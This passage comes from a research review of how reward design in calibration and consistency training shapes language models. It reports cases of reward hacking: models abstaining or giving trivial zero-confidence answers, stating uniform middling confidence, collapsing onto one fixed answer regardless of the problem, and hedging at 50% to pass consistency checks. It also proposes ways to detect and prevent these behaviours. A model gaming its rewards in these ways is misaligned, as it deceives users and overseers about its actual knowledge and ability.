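DeepMath also shows how difficulty ratings can be unreliable when a language model makes them from the text of the problems. GPT-4o had rated the problems, but Qwen 2.5 3B, trained for correctness alone, solved 42% of the "hard" ones and only 39% of the "medium" ones. An auditor who matched problems by these ratings would put those two groups in the wrong order for this model.

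### When models find the way out

Damani and colleagues designed a small task to test whether the logarithmic score would make a model give up. The model sees up to five random draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and has to predict the next draw. The prompt also allows it to answer −1 with zero confidence if it is very unsure.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Brier-1 predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. When trained with a logarithmic score added to the correctness reward instead, it gave up nearly every time by answering −1, and got none right. Giving up earns 0 under both rewards. For a prediction with a 34% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns on average about 0.12 under Brier-1 but about −0.30 under the logarithmic reward, so giving up scores higher under the logarithmic reward.

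The same logarithmic reward did much less damage on HotpotQA, where the model answered 59.5% of questions correctly, compared with 62.1% under Brier-1. Damani and colleagues saw no evidence of giving up on this dataset, and they suggest that the problem depends on the data and model size.

Another difference is that the prompt in the small task gave the model the option of giving up, so the model was likely to try it early in training and earn reward for it. This matters for consistency training because a model doesn't have to discover answers like "it is unclear" or 50%, which are already ordinary answers to a forecasting question.

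The HotpotQA comparison could also have missed some giving up. Damani and colleagues trained on a version in which many questions lacked relevant passages, but the 59.5% comes from test questions that kept both relevant passages. A model that had learned to give up only when information was missing would score nearly normally on that test. Developers who look for strategic hedging should therefore test on the kinds of question where hedging would earn the most reward, and report those results separately.

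### Rewarding the confidence but not the answer

Damani and colleagues also took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further for calibration alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. Tan and colleagues got almost the same result with two calibration-only rewards on every dataset they used for Qwen 2.5 3B.

A partial solution is to let the calibration reward change how the model states its confidence but not how it answers. When Damani and colleagues trained only on the parts of the output that discussed and stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was small, at 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model can produce this result by stating about the same middling confidence for most answers,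 which is another way to score well while conveying little. Brier-1, which trained the answer and the confidence together, had an AUROC of 0.69.

This separation wouldn't help with consistency checks on forecasts, because the answer is itself a probability. Any reward that changes the probability also changes how far the model commits itself.

Damani and colleagues also tested a reward for abstaining that was half the reward for a right answer, with nothing for a wrong one. They warn that a model trained this way may stop attempting hard questions and so never learn to answer them. If consistency training had the same effect, a model that began hedging to avoid penalties could become actually worse at the checked questions, and its hedges would then look honest. Their result shows little sign of this harm, since the model still answered 62.1% of questions correctly when prompted not to abstain,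 compared with 63.0% after ordinary accuracy training. But the possibility is another reason to measure difficulty with a copy of the model saved before training.

Even when giving up brings no advantage, the shape of a reward can affect how cautious a model becomes. Tan and colleagues compared several rewards under which stating honest confidence is always best, but which can penalize errors in one direction more than the other. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating either 80% or 40% confidence lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under Brier-1. Under the paper's Brier-log Hybrid reward, stating 80% lowers it by about 0.08 and stating 40% by about 0.04. A model that can't judge its chances precisely therefore does better under the second reward by erring on the low side.

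Among the rewards that scored confidence, Qwen 2.5 3B was most lightly punished for overconfidence under one that left it overconfident by 18 percentage points on BigMath. It was overconfident by about 2 points under Brier-1 and by less than 1 under Brier-log Hybrid. Accuracy was about 67% in all three cases. The order was less regular on other datasets, particularly among rewards that differed only slightly. Still, two models can be equally accurate and have equally strong incentives to be honest, yet differ in how readily they express confidence. If trainers use one reward for forecasts and another for open-ended questions, that difference alone could make hedges cluster on the forecasts.

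Label-based training can also make a model more consistent without a consistency reward. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in the distinct answers. Only one answer could be right, so the total should be at most 1. Totals for the Brier-1 model clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On other datasets they were too high, but closer to 1 than those of a model trained only for accuracy. Some of this improvement may reflect lower confidence. The accuracy-trained model stated a confidence of 0.9 or more for almost every answer, so two different answers would usually total at least 1.8. Stating lower confidence would reduce the total even if the model knew no more than before.

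### Rewards for agreement produce confident answers

A reward for consistency doesn't always encourage hedging. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) drew 32 answers to each mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gave a reward of 1 point to every answer that matched the most common one, without using labels.

With two of the three training sets, the model rewarded for agreement did about as well on new problems as one trained on the correct answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, its accuracy rose for roughly 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as its reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem.

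Shafayat and colleagues point out that always giving the same answer is an optimal policy, since identical answers always agree. The model settled on a fixed answer instead of hedging, and the scoring helps explain why. Only replies with an extractable final answer could vote, so a reply that just explained why the problem was too hard could not match the winning answer. Brier-2, in contrast, gives "Unknown" with zero confidence a better score than an honest attempt that will probably fail. Models seem to drift towards the easiest response that scores well, which is a noncommittal answer only if the scoring allows one.

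If a model is rewarded for giving the same answer to paraphrases of a question, any fixed answer earns the reward, including "yes" to everything. Adding a negation check would rule out constant "yes" answers, because answering "yes" to both a question and its negation is a contradiction. But a forecaster that gives every question the same probability can still pass both checks by hedging at 50%, the only constant value for which the probabilities of a question and its negation sum to 1.

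The collapse came sooner on harder data. On MATH, which is easier than DAPO, it appeared only after more than two passes through the training set. When the researchers trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, the model kept its gains through three passes. They could identify that third without labels by choosing the problems on which the model's samples agreed most often. They suggest that models learn to answer hard problems consistently more easily than they learn to solve them. Brier-2 also did the most damage where honest attempts earned the least reward, so consistency training on hard forecasts may be more likely to cause hedging than the same training on easy ones.

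The amount of data may matter too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on a test of only 30 problems, it settled on one answer to each and its accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that a model can satisfy the reward on so few problems by learning a separate answer for each, whereas a constant supply of new problems leads it to find a shortcut that works on all of them. If hedging develops in the same way, a model that sees thousands of different consistency checks is more likely to learn a general habit of hedging than one that sees the same few dozen repeatedly.

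Two remedies helped without changing the form of the reward. In one, the researchers computed the most common answers once, from the original model, and trained against those fixed answers. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the majority answer. In the other, they held out a labelled 1% of DAPO and stopped training when accuracy on it peaked. A developer who trains on consistency could use a small labelled set the same way, tracking abstentions on it as well as accuracy.

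### The closest design to a direct test

None of these experiments varied which questions went through a consistency check, so none of them tests whether hedging follows exposure. Paleka and colleagues didn't test this either, since they tried to make a forecaster more consistent by adjusting its answers, without training the model. Yuan and colleagues trained a model with a consistency penalty and applied their accuracy term only to the real questions. Comparing how far its forecasts moved towards 50% on real and synthetic questions would be informative, but the two kinds of question also differ in how they were written.

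The HotpotQA-Modified experiment comes closest to testing whether hedging follows exposure to consistency checks. Tan and colleagues set difficulty at random, trained copies of the same model under different rewards, and counted abstentions at each difficulty level. A developer could extend this design by randomly choosing which question types get consistency checks. Every type would include questions with and without their relevant passages, so there would be easy and hard questions in both the checked and unchecked groups, and nobody would have to estimate difficulty. If hedging follows exposure, the model should abstain more on checked types than on unchecked types when the relevant passages are missing from both.

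The published results suggest how such a test could go wrong. If the training questions are too easy, the model may never learn to hedge, as on BigMath, and finding no effect would be weak evidence about harder questions. If answering reduces the reward too much, the model may give up on everything, as on DeepMath, leaving no difference to measure between checked and unchecked types. The developer should therefore try several penalty weights and include a copy trained without the checks, in case hedging spreads to the unchecked types.
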